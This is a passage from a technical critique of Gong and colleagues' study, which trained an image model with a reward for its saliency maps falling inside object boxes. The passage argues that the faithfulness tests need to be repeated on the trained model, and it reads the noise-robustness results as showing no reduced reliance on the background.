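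The maps did well in deletion tests, but Gong and colleagues ran those tests on a model that had not yet been trained on the map reward. This training can make the maps less faithful, because it rewards any change that moves the map into the box, including changes that break the map's connection with the answer. The deletion tests therefore need to be repeated on the trained model.

One of their experiments tests reliance without using the maps, by adding noise to the foreground or background of the test images and measuring accuracy. Light noise in the foreground lowered the original model's accuracy by 10.0 percentage points and the trained model's by 16.4. Strong noise in the background lowered both models' accuracy by 15.4 points, which does not support Gong and colleagues' claim that background noise hurt the trained model less. The training seems to have made the model rely more on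 the relevant region, but no less on the rest of the image.
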